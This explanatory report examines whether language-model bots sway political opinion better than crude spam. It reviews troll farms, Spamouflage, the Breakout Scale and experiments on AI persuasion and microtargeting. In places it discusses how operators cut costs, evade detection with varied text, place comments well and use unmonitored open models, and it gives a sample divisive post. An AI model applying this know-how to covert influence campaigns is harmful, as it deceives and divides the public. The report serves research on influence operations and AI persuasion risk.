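# Can Language-Model Bots Persuade with Polarising Political Content Better than Crude Bot Spam?

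## What separates bot spam from well-aimed polarising persuasion?

A bot is a social media account run wholly or mostly by software. Political operators were using bots in large numbers by 2014, mainly to push hashtags up the trending lists or to make an opinion look common. Most of the bots' posts were crude spam, meaning high-volume, repetitive or badly written output made with little regard for who reads it. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write and converse. A bot connected to one varies its posts, tailors them to the reader and replies to people. Whether such language-model bots achieve more than spam depends partly on the evidence and partly on how "more" is defined.

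### Bots, operations and polarising content

Researchers define "bot" in different ways. The definitions in *Exploring social bots* (2024) range from any account under even partial software control to programs that write their own content and try to mimic people. A loose definition suits political accounts, since some are what *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) calls cyborgs, accounts that a person runs some of the time and software runs the rest. Trolls are different because people mostly run those accounts by hand, as *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) explains.

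Bots also differ in how closely they imitate people. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) puts spam bots at the low end, since they send many messages and hardly imitate people. In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) attribute about 20 per cent of social media chatter on global events to bots, though the figure would change with the definition of a bot. Bots in their study relied on whatever was easy to automate, such as hashtags, while people replied to one another, although replies are now easy to automate too.

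An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Goldstein, Sastry, Musser and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, use a similar definition and add that the message itself may be true.

Polarising content sets political or social groups against each other. Suppose a town council proposes that dogs in Miller Park wear leads before 9 am, and forty spam accounts post the same line.

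> SAY NO to the lead rule!!! Save Miller Park!!! #FreeTheDogs

A language-model bot posts once, under the local newspaper's story.

> Walked my dog here for twenty years without one complaint. Then the new flats went up and suddenly we need rules. Funny who the council listens to.

The second post turns the lead rule into a contest between old residents and newcomers without telling readers anything more about dogs. The result is issue polarisation if the town's views on leads move further apart, and affective polarisation if the two groups come to dislike and distrust each other, whatever they think about leads.

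The two posts differ in several ways at once. One is fluent, divisive and well placed, while the other relies on repetition. But forty accounts could also paste a divisive message such as "NEWCOMERS GO HOME", and a language model could write a patient, conciliatory case against the rule. An experiment that compared only a clever polarising post with spam could not show which property caused any difference in persuasion.

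Where a bot posts may matter as much as how well it writes. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, compared bot data from 2018–2023 with data from 2024–2025 for *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), by Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts of a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. The older accounts mostly interacted with each other, while the newer ones left comments tailored to the topic under posts by journalists and influencers who already had an audience. The report's suggestion that a few well-placed comments can shape perceptions is still a hypothesis, because Cyabra described the bots' behaviour and reported no measure of attitudes.

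### Four meanings of "outperform"

EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares methods for assessing disinformation and finds that analysts use "impact", "effect" and "effectiveness" in different ways. "Outperform" can also mean several things. A bot might change more attitudes than spam does, so that more people end up opposing the lead rule. It might draw more attention, including authentic engagement (likes, shares and replies from real people outside the operation). It might leave groups more hostile to each other. Or it might do one of these things at a lower cost per person influenced.

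A bot can succeed by one measure and fail by another. A post that infuriates both camps may collect thousands of replies without changing any reader's view of the lead rule. On Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, a language-model bot called CommentRobot wrote comments under users' posts. According to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), other people then engaged more with those posts, but users did not post more overall. Spam may work perfectly well for an operator who only wants to distract people from an awkward story, since the quality of each message matters far less for that purpose, as Goldstein and colleagues point out.

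Spam is also very cheap. In late 2025 Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €252 on commercial packages and received about 99,000 fake comments, likes, shares and views, at roughly a quarter of a euro cent each. None of this activity came from real people paying attention, so we can infer little from its price about what it costs to influence people.

### From writing to lasting change

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion in 1992 as two steps: a person must receive a message and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, object that almost all research on language models has tested only acceptance, by putting the message straight in front of survey participants. Dividing each step in two gives a simple product:

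lasting influence = people reached × share who pay attention × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts

When the factors are multiplied, one close to zero keeps the product small, however high the others are. The team ran an advertisement on Meta that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (under 1 per cent) wrote at least two messages. In the team's first survey experiment, a persuasive chatbot had raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points roughly a month later, so nearly 40 per cent of the effect lasted. Multiplying 8,253 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.38 gives fewer than four people still persuaded after a month. Even that estimate assumes that Meta users respond like paid survey participants, which the transcripts gave the team reason to doubt.

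Better writing most directly influences the third factor, the effect on each person who pays attention. It may also raise the second, since a remark that seems to come from a neighbour is harder to scroll past than a slogan. It has less influence on reach. Goldstein and colleagues list resources, message quality and detectability as the limits on existing operations. Resources and detectability both affect reach, because money buys accounts and exposure, and platforms remove the accounts they detect. Varied text can help accounts survive, and sharing brings a post more readers, but better wording cannot help a post that the platform shows to nobody. On the last factor, how long the effect persists, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month after conversations with OpenAI's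 GPT-4o. That figure does not show whether better writing makes an effect last longer.

The product is a simplification. Raising one factor can lower another, as when an angrier post gains attention but loses agreement. The third factor is also an average, which can hide polarisation. If the dog-walker's post moves old residents 10 points against the rule and newcomers 10 points in favour, and the groups are of equal size, the average effect is zero even though the groups are now 20 points further apart. Measuring division therefore requires calculating the effect on each group separately.

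Dividing an operation's spending by the product gives the cost per person influenced. Chen and colleagues estimate it at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for ordinary campaign advertising. That ranking depends on how much of the effect measured in surveys is assumed to survive in the real world. The team asked 12 experts to estimate this for advertisements; the median guess was 14 per cent and the lowest 1 per cent. They used the lowest for advertisements and applied no discount to chatbots, an asymmetry they acknowledge. With the median guess, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, making it cheaper than chatbots.

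### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Experiments are best at measuring the third factor. In Hackenburg and colleagues' design, UK adults first rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. A random draw then sent some of them into a conversation with a language model under instructions to persuade them, and others into a control group with no persuasive conversation. Everyone rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the gap between the groups at the end:

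persuasive effect = average rating in the treated group − average rating in the control group

If the treated group averages 58 and the control group 50, the effect is 8 points. Random assignment should make the groups alike in age, party and everything else, apart from chance differences. Without a control group, a researcher would credit the bot with shifts that came from the day's news or from answering the same question twice.

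Two 2026 experiments compared persuasive chatbots with different control groups, but neither included anything like crude spam. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), control participants chatted through the same interface about neutral subjects such as recycling or antibiotics, which cancels out any effect of simply talking to a machine. The researchers also counted signatures on real petitions, since a changed rating may not lead to action. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had some participants watch an unrelated video, some watch a 30–60 second video of a person arguing for the tuition policy, and some talk to a chatbot. Compared with the unrelated video, the human advocate raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3 on average. But a typical chatbot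 conversation ran to seven turns and about 600 words from the bot, so the two differed in format as well as author. The older models in the 2025 study had only tied with advertisements.

Results from different studies are not always directly comparable. Hackenburg and colleagues report movement along a 0–100 scale. The 13.5 and 20.3 above are increases in the share of people who expressed any support, after the researchers collapsed a five-point scale into two categories. Someone who moves from neutral to mild agreement counts fully toward the second measure but registers only a modest change on the first. Readers' ratings of how convincing a text seems cannot replace either measure because, as Chen and colleagues noted in 2025, they rarely correspond to actual changes in attitude.

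### The Breakout Scale

Investigators of real operations seldom have a control group. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that influence means a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened anyway, and that visibility is at most a step towards measuring it. Investigators can usually observe visibility, though, and the Breakout Scale grades it. Ben Nimmo, an influence operations investigator, introduced the scale in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020) and explained it further in his chapter of *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022). To apply it, an investigator asks how many communities see the content and how many platforms carry it. A community here is a group of like-minded people who share a source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper.

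| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that post a single message and retweet only each other |
| Two | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that put forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums and rarely drew a real user |
| Three | Several platforms, with several communities on each | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media covered it |
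| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | Venezuela's foreign minister retweeting a video from Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation |
| Six | It causes a policy response or other concrete action, or credibly threatens to | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had run |

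Long campaigns move up and down the scale. Spamouflage mostly stayed at Category Two, but one retweet to 1.7 million followers briefly lifted it to Category Five. A high category can therefore reflect one politician's careless retweet more than the quality of the writing. Nimmo is explicit that the scale measures potential impact. An operation has to be seen to succeed, but one that millions see may still fail.

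*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but is a poor fit for those that build relationships inside a community. The AI company Anthropic had made the same point in April 2025, after it disrupted an operation that used its models to run fake personas for clients. A language-model bot that spent months talking to two hundred people in one forum would be rated Category One even if it persuaded all of them.

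### The forecast of January 2023

In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory published a report predicting how language models would change influence operations. The report grew out of an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts and groups the expected changes into actors, behaviour and content.

Goldstein and colleagues expected falling costs to attract a larger and more varied group of propagandists, and firms that sell propaganda for hire to gain from automating the writing. They expected larger campaigns, cheaper versions of old tactics, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it on others, and new tactics, such as chatbots that hold personal conversations with their targets. They thought the content would become more credible and persuasive, especially where operators lack knowledge of their audience's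 language or culture. They also thought it would be harder to discover, because investigators had often caught bot networks by finding identical text, or "copypasta", across many accounts, and a language model can word each post differently.

The team was highly confident that language models would be useful to influence operations, but much less confident about how. They described their technical projections as "not intended as explicit forecasts", so scoring them as forecasts is a little unfair. Some of the expected changes are also hard to check. If propaganda does become less discoverable, for example, the best evidence of that change will be missing from public records.

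In their economic argument, let *w* be the hourly wage, *H* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *R* the number a person can check in an hour, *p* the share of machine-written posts good enough to use, and *c* the model's cost per post. A usable post costs *w*/*H* when a person writes it, and (*c* + *w*/*R*)/*p* when a model drafts and a person checks. With *c* close to zero, the model is cheaper whenever *R*/*H* is greater than 1/*p*. For example, if one draft in five is usable, the model is cheaper when a person can check more than five posts in the time it takes to write one.

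Language models cost less than human writers, but a spam network employs hardly any writers because it pastes the same line repeatedly. Compared with spam, a language model adds a small cost to every post, which the operator recovers only if more people notice the posts, change their minds or keep their new views.

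## How much influence did crude bots and troll farms have?

The baseline for judging language-model bots is what influence campaigns achieved before them. Russia's Internet Research Agency paid hundreds of people to pose as Americans online, while China's Spamouflage posted huge volumes of material that few people outside the network read. The main studies of effects on attitudes concern the Russian accounts, so the best-measured campaign was much more skilful than spam.

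### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg that the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin funded and directed. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) contains much of what is publicly known about it. In 2015 about 400 people worked there in 12-hour shifts. Ludmila Savchuk, a former employee, described a quota per shift of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. The non-political posts, about cakes or music, made each fake persona seem like an ordinary person. Managers penalised staff who copied old posts. Staff on the American desk read tens of thousands of comments by Americans to learn how they wrote, and their training warned them against crude language that would repel readers.

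The agency wrote for opposing audiences at once. Its Facebook pages included "Blacktivist", "Being Patriotic", "LGBT United" and "Army of Jesus". In May 2016 its "Heart of Texas" page, which eventually had over 250,000 followers, advertised a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Its "United Muslims of America" page advertised a rally in defence of Islam at the same place and time. People came to both, and the two crowds traded verbal attacks in front of local news crews. The advertising cost $200. Although the agency played both sides on race and religion, the committee found that its activity almost invariably favoured Donald Trump in the election.

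*Troll Factories*, by Warren and Linvill, sorts the agency's Twitter accounts into five types: right trolls, left trolls, news feeds, "hashtag gamers" and fearmongers, who spread invented news stories. "Troll" is a slightly misleading word for the partisan accounts, which won attention by agreeing with people. When Linvill and co-authors studied the replies, they found that users overwhelmingly supported what the accounts said, especially when an account claimed to belong to the users' own political camp.

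The committee counted 76.5 million likes, shares, comments and reactions on the agency's Facebook pages and 187 million on its Instagram accounts. But a like from someone who already agrees is weak evidence of persuasion. The committee also judged that the agency probably used automated accounts to retweet selected messages.

### Spamouflage and Doppelgänger

Spamouflage got its name because its accounts hid a little political content among cat pictures, landscapes and sports clips to try to get past detection algorithms, as CyberScoop reported. The first report on the network, *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019), described hijacked and fake accounts boosting Chinese-language videos against the protesters, and called the operation prolific but "ultimately low-impact".

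Twitter had disclosed a Chinese state-backed campaign against the same protests a month earlier. According to DFRLab's *Twitter’s Hong Kong Archives* (2019), the company published the posts of the 936 most active accounts and described a spammy network of about 200,000 more. Some accounts at the centre of the retweet network had previously promoted the sex industry. *Tweeting through the Great Firewall* (2019) found that the operators behaved like marketing spammers and did not try to join the communities they might have influenced.

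Spamouflage kept growing without becoming much more effective. Meta's *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) traced it across more than 50 apps and linked it to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages, according to The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted ‘largest known cross-platform’ China-linked disinformation campaign*. In DW's *Meta uncovers world's 'largest' spam campaign to boost China* (2023), Ben Nimmo, by then at Meta, called it the largest known covert influence operation, "though unsuccessful".

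While hundreds of the operation's accounts remained obvious fakes, its operators began to experiment with believable personas, such as an American businessman and young women interested in geopolitics. Graphika, the network-analysis firm that had named the operation, found that these personas were the main source of genuine engagement. This is about as close as the early evidence gets to a comparison of crude and careful accounts under one operator. The comparison is loose, because the personas differed from the spam accounts in several ways and Graphika measured engagement, not opinion.

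Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that EU DisinfoLab exposed in September 2022, cloned the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian* and filled the clones with articles against Ukraine and Western sanctions. It used fake accounts and Facebook advertisements to send readers there. The cloned sites gave the articles the credibility of a real newspaper, which a bot account with no followers cannot do. But readers had to see a link and click on it first, so the campaign still depended on disposable accounts for its reach.

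### Did the Russian accounts change anyone's mind?

The most informative study of the 2016 election is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans who agreed to share their Twitter account names, first in April 2016 and last just before the November vote. The researchers then collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and searched them for posts by accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

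Exposure to the Russian posts was extremely uneven. One per cent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of it, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. Strong Republicans saw roughly nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents. Most exposure came through retweets by ordinary people the respondents followed. In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent's timeline held no Russian posts. The average was about 4 a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians.

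The team compared each person's answers before and after the campaign. On eight policy issues and on ideology, people with more exposure did not move towards Trump's positions or come to see the two candidates as further apart (the study's definition of polarisation). The estimated effect of the Russian posts on voting was a 0.18-point fall in support for Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Only about 21 per cent of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, even the top of that interval amounts to roughly 0.16 points across the electorate (0.21 × 0.78), compared with Trump's winning margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin.

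Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, studied a later period and asked more about hostility. Their respondents were 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week and answered surveys in October and November 2017. Two of the six outcomes measured affective polarisation, using a 0–100 rating of the other party and questions about working with its members or having one marry into the family. Two more measured political views, and the last two tracked which political accounts people followed. Interacting with IRA accounts was not significantly associated with any of the six outcomes. Among people who interacted with IRA accounts, those interactions made up about 0.1 per cent of their likes, mentions and retweets.

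### What these studies can and cannot rule out

Bail and colleagues' main comparison was between only 44 respondents who first had contact with an IRA account between the two surveys and 1,106 controls. A plain comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations. If ratings of the other party had a standard deviation of 25 points, that margin would be about 7.5 points, and the study could easily miss a shift of 5. A larger test over two years, with 213 people who had been in contact with the accounts, also found no effect, but the only outcome available was a five-point ideology scale. Twitter had also suspended many of the accounts by late 2017, so fewer were active.

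Eady and colleagues set tighter limits. They could reject a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 outcomes, and their estimates were around 0.05. But they also cite a large field experiment in which targeted issue advertisements moved attitudes by only about 0.01 standard deviations, an effect that would be too small to detect in their data.

Neither team could ethically assign people at random to see Russian posts. Following the same people over time removes the influence of fixed characteristics, such as age or upbringing, but not of changes that would have happened anyway. Many strong Republicans probably warmed to Trump during 2016 once he was the nominee, and they also saw the most Russian posts. That should have made the posts look more effective than they were, which makes the null result a little more convincing. But the studies could also have understated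 the posts' effect, because committed partisans already near the end of a scale have little room to move. Both studies cover only Twitter, although the IRA drew far more engagement on Instagram.

Two studies suggest otherwise. *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) followed a much broader set of users over a longer period and found that their behaviour changed significantly after contact with the IRA. Without a suitable comparison group, however, such a change may reflect whatever news prompted the contact.

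*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) uses the holidays taken by IRA staff as a natural experiment. Russian trolling on Twitter fell by 35 per cent on Russian public holidays, which should have no other connection with American politics. On those days, the Republican chance of winning the 2016 election, as implied by prices on the betting site PredictIt, fell by about one percentage point. Almond and colleagues read this as consistent with successful interference. The method avoids the problem of who chooses to see the posts, but it rests on just 15 holidays, and betting prices reflect what traders expect, not how people vote. Also, if months of posts had changed voters' minds, one quiet day should barely change the odds. It seems likelier that traders were reacting to the day's online chatter.

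The evidence makes a large effect on the average American Twitter user very unlikely, though small effects, or larger ones among a few receptive people, remain possible. This matters for language-model bots because the IRA already had much of what a language model offers a spammer: varied text, believable personas and messages aimed at particular groups. Even so, it mostly reached people who agreed with it. There is little reason to expect better results from a bot that wrote only as well as the IRA's staff and reached the same audience. However, the IRA could not hold a long private conversation with each of millions of readers, and these studies do not test the effect of such conversations.

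### Why spam persuades so few people

Crude spam starts from a much weaker position than the IRA did. The product of reach, attention, effect and persistence shows where it fails.

The first problem for crude bots is reaching real people, because a new spam account has no real followers and its posts go mostly to other accounts in the same network. The Hong Kong accounts that behaved like marketing spam had done little to build an audience that cared about politics, and people who follow an account for pornography are unlikely to keep following it when it posts about an extradition bill.

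Duplicated text weakens a bot campaign in several ways. The fortieth copy of "SAY NO to the lead rule!!!" gives a resident of Miller Park no argument that the first did not, and anyone who notices the repetition can tell that something is wrong. The identical wording also makes all forty accounts easy for the platform to find. Repetition might make an opinion look popular, but only to readers who think forty separate people wrote the posts.

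The last difficulty is that these accounts tend to attract politically engaged people, who have usually made up their minds. In Bail and colleagues' data, the strongest predictor of interacting with IRA accounts was how much a person already followed politicians and commentators from their own side, and the second strongest was interest in politics. This evidence comes from the IRA's more careful accounts, and a crude network has even less to offer an undecided reader. Better writing would help with the duplication, but it would do less to change who chooses to engage.

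### What spam can still do

Spam can be useful without changing anyone's mind. Its simplest use is inflating counts. Fake likes and views, such as those the Riga researchers bought, can make a post look popular to a reader or to a ranking system that treats engagement as a sign of quality. Trending lists respond to sudden bursts of posts, which a bot network can produce on demand. The political gain comes if real users or journalists then take up the topic. Twitter identified 50,258 Russian-linked automated accounts that had posted about the election during the 2016 campaign, though it could not definitively link them to the IRA.

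Spam can also bury information. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that during the November 2022 protests against China's Covid lockdowns, people who searched Twitter for the names of major Chinese cities found pornography, escort advertisements and gambling posts. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then head of product at X (as Twitter is now called), accused the Chinese government of flooding search results in this way whenever there was unrest, using a pool of 5 to 10 million old accounts. Commercial spammers also post escort and gambling advertisements, so the attribution to the government rests largely on Bier's word. Whoever sends it, this spam can keep people from finding out where a protest is without persuading them of anything.

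Troll farms also harass people, and here too volume matters more than style. In October 2018, Twitter users were already attacking a woman they had nicknamed "Cornerstore Caroline", so IRA trolls only had to add to the anger. Linvill estimated that on one day the trolls produced as much as a quarter of all Twitter activity about her, or hundreds of tweets and retweets, according to Charlotte Magazine's *Clemson Profs Unveil Russian Trolls’ Information War, Tweet By Tweet*. Warren believed that the aim was to encourage violence.

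### The bot farm of August 2026

Mass bot networks still operate now that language models are available. On 27 August 2026, X said it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted against AI data centres in the United States (Moon, 2026, *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*). The posts argued that data centres raise household electricity bills and strain the grid, and that ordinary families subsidise wealthy AI companies. Some included cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at consumers' expense. X said it had suspended the accounts that broke its rules.

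The 200 accounts are 0.1 per cent of the network, and X did not explain what the others were doing. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* pointed out that X also gave no details of the operators, their ties to China or how many people the posts reached. Another reason to want the underlying data is that Elon Musk, who controls X, builds AI data centres. The network is close in size to the 200,000 spam accounts that Twitter reported in 2019, so X's claim, if accurate, suggests that operators still find such networks worth running seven years later. The claim does not show that the 200 accounts changed anyone's opinion. X itself called the debate legitimate, and many Americans had their own reasons to worry about their electricity bills.

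## Is a message written by a language model as persuasive as one written by a person?

On average, a single text written by a language model changes readers' views about as much as one written by a person. This was already roughly true of the models of 2022, and in the latest tests models were slightly more persuasive than people. But the people in these comparisons were trying to write persuasively, and almost no experiment has compared a model with spam. The experiments below all test one-way messages, such as posts, articles and advertisements.

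### Propaganda articles by GPT-3

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared real propaganda with articles written by GPT-3. GPT-3 was one of OpenAI's main language models before ChatGPT, and it wrote much less reliably than current models. The researchers took six English-language articles, each 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style, then had it write three versions.

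In December 2021 the team surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person rated six claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. They rated four claims without reading anything, as a control, and two after reading an article. Without an article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4 per cent after reading the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent after reading GPT-3's version.

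With a little human help, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of the 18 articles never made the intended claim, and without them agreement rose to 45.6 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the figure for the original. Prompts in better English raised agreement to 46.4 per cent (the real propaganda contained typos). With edited prompts and only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 per cent, higher than for the original propaganda. That last figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best articles using results from the same survey, and some of those articles scored well partly by chance. A real propagandist would also have to guess which draft would do best or pay for a survey to find out.

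Discarding the failed drafts is much easier. Of the 18 articles, 16 were usable, so *p* in the cost formula from the January 2023 forecast is 0.89. At that rate, a model that costs almost nothing to run is cheaper than a human writer if a person can check at least 1.13 articles in the time it takes to write one.

A rise of 19 to 23 points is very large for political persuasion. One likely reason is that many respondents had never heard the claims before and so had no existing opinion about them. The experiment therefore tells us more about whether people believe unfamiliar claims than about whether they change their minds on familiar issues.

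### Arguments about familiar policies

Effects were much smaller on policies that people already had views about. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message of roughly 200 words and then rated their support again. Two of the experiments compared GPT-3 or its successor GPT-3.5 with lay writers. For the first of these, the researchers offered $100 to the person whose message persuaded readers most.

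Compared with an irrelevant text, the model's messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and the lay writers' messages raised it by 3.4. For a ban on assault weapons, the figures were 1.8 for the model and 2.4 for the lay writers. Neither difference between the model and the lay writers was statistically significant, but when effects are this small, a study can miss a proportionally large difference. The 95 per cent interval for the difference on the weapons ban ran from a 1.7-point advantage for the lay writers to a 0.7-point advantage for the model, a wide range when the whole effect is about 2 points.

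Bai and colleagues also tested human selection, but more realistically, by asking people to pick the most persuasive of five model-written messages without any survey results. Across the two experiments, the chosen messages were about 0.9 points more persuasive than unselected ones, a gain of borderline statistical significance.

About 94 per cent of the people who read a model's message on the weapons ban thought a human had written it. Readers still judged the supposed writers of the model's texts to be better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers, who seemed more inclined to tell stories and perhaps more distinctive. Word counts fit these impressions. "I", "me" and similar words made up 0.66 per cent of the human texts and 0.01 per cent of the model's, which used "we" more often. The team's analysis suggests that the two kinds of text persuaded people for partly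 different reasons, but this sort of analysis is weak evidence about causes.

These differences matter for polarising bots. The dog-walker's post about Miller Park is a first-person story that expresses a grudge, which is closer to what the lay writers produced than to what GPT-3 wrote by default. A model can write that way if told to, but Bai and colleagues tested GPT-3's default style rather than a partisan persona.

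### Why larger models add little

If GPT-3 could match lay writers, a much larger model might beat them easily. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in April and May 2024 in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues, such as assisted suicide and foreign aid, and showed them to a large share of 25,982 participants. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret, but the team assumed each had at least 300 billion parameters.

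A model of average size, 37.9 billion parameters, moved readers by 5.77 points. The fitted relationship between size and effect was roughly

persuasive effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters ÷ 37.9 billion)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula every doubling in size adds the same 0.87 points. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters takes 7 billion more, while going from 150 to 300 billion takes 150 billion more and buys no greater improvement. That is what diminishing returns means here.

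The true curve may be even flatter. Another function fitted the data somewhat better and implies that increasing a model's size from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters would add less than 1 point, compared with 2.9 under the formula above. But a third function, which fitted a little less well, implies a gain of perhaps 5 points for much larger models.

To find out why model size helped at all, Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was legible, addressed the right issue and argued for the right side. Only this score, and not message length, emotional language or moral language, reliably predicted how persuasive a model was. Once the team adjusted for the score, size no longer had a significant effect. The largest models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on this measure. The adjustment does not prove that meeting these basic requirements made the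 messages more persuasive, since the score may be correlated with other qualities that nobody measured.

No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, which were a demanding benchmark because an earlier experiment had already found them persuasive. Qwen1.5-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus. An operator who only needs single messages therefore has little reason to pay for the best model, and can use one whose use no AI company can monitor.

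The study provides less evidence about models that improved in ways other than size. The team did not train any model specifically to persuade, and since 2024 developers have changed much more than the number of parameters.

### Tailoring the message to the reader

Political campaigns have long practised microtargeting, which means sending people different messages based on what the campaign knows about them. Language models make this very cheap because they can write a new message for every reader, but it is much less clear whether they make it effective.

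*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's starting position, or for one side if the person started out neutral. Some participants read a generic message. Others read one that GPT-4 wrote after receiving their age, religion, occupation, party and other details, which it was told not to mention openly. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, either a direct argument or an interview that encouraged them to examine their own views.

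Every version moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points except the interview about immigration, which had no significant effect. The tailored message was not clearly more persuasive than the generic one, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points. Conversation brought no clear gain either, but the team deliberately kept the conversations short.

Argyle and colleagues also asked participants whether people who disagreed with them were reasonable and deserved respect. Those who had read a single message generally moved closer to their opponents on policy but thought no better of them, so issue polarisation fell while affective polarisation did not.

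In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write generic messages, messages tailored to the reader and, as a control, messages tailored to the wrong person, such as a text for an older conservative shown to a young left-wing reader. Across four issues, the generic message moved opinion by 6.2 points, the correctly tailored one by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.1. Only the gap between the generic and the wrongly tailored message was statistically significant overall. On sanctions against China, the generic message also beat the correctly tailored one, by 11.9 points to 7.3. Giving GPT-4 more personal details did not make its messages more persuasive.

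One possible explanation is that GPT-4 relied on stereotypes of the groups it was writing for. Another is that the best argument for a policy is much the same for everyone. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that a null result from one model and one prompting method does not show that tailoring cannot work.

There is some evidence that tailoring works. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to the politicians who used them. However, the experiment compared matching messages with mismatched ones, such as a conservative appeal to a liberal, so a generic message might have done just as well as a matching one. The result is compatible with Hackenburg and Margetts's finding that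 wrongly tailored messages do worst.

Misjudging the reader may therefore reduce a bot's persuasiveness more than judging correctly increases it. A bot commenting under a newspaper story usually has no information about who will read the comment, but it can use the story's topic and town, for example by mentioning the new flats beside Miller Park. Tailoring a comment to a local dispute is probably easier for a bot than tailoring it to a person and may work better, but none of these experiments tested it.

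### The average across seven studies

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the experiments by Goldstein and Bai. The average difference between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that average difference is half a point, and the interval runs from about 1 point in people's favour to about 2 in the models'.

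The individual results varied a lot around this average. The team estimated that 76 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The model, the subject and the format (a single message or a conversation) did not explain the variation individually, but together they accounted for 82 per cent of it. Single messages did worse than conversations.

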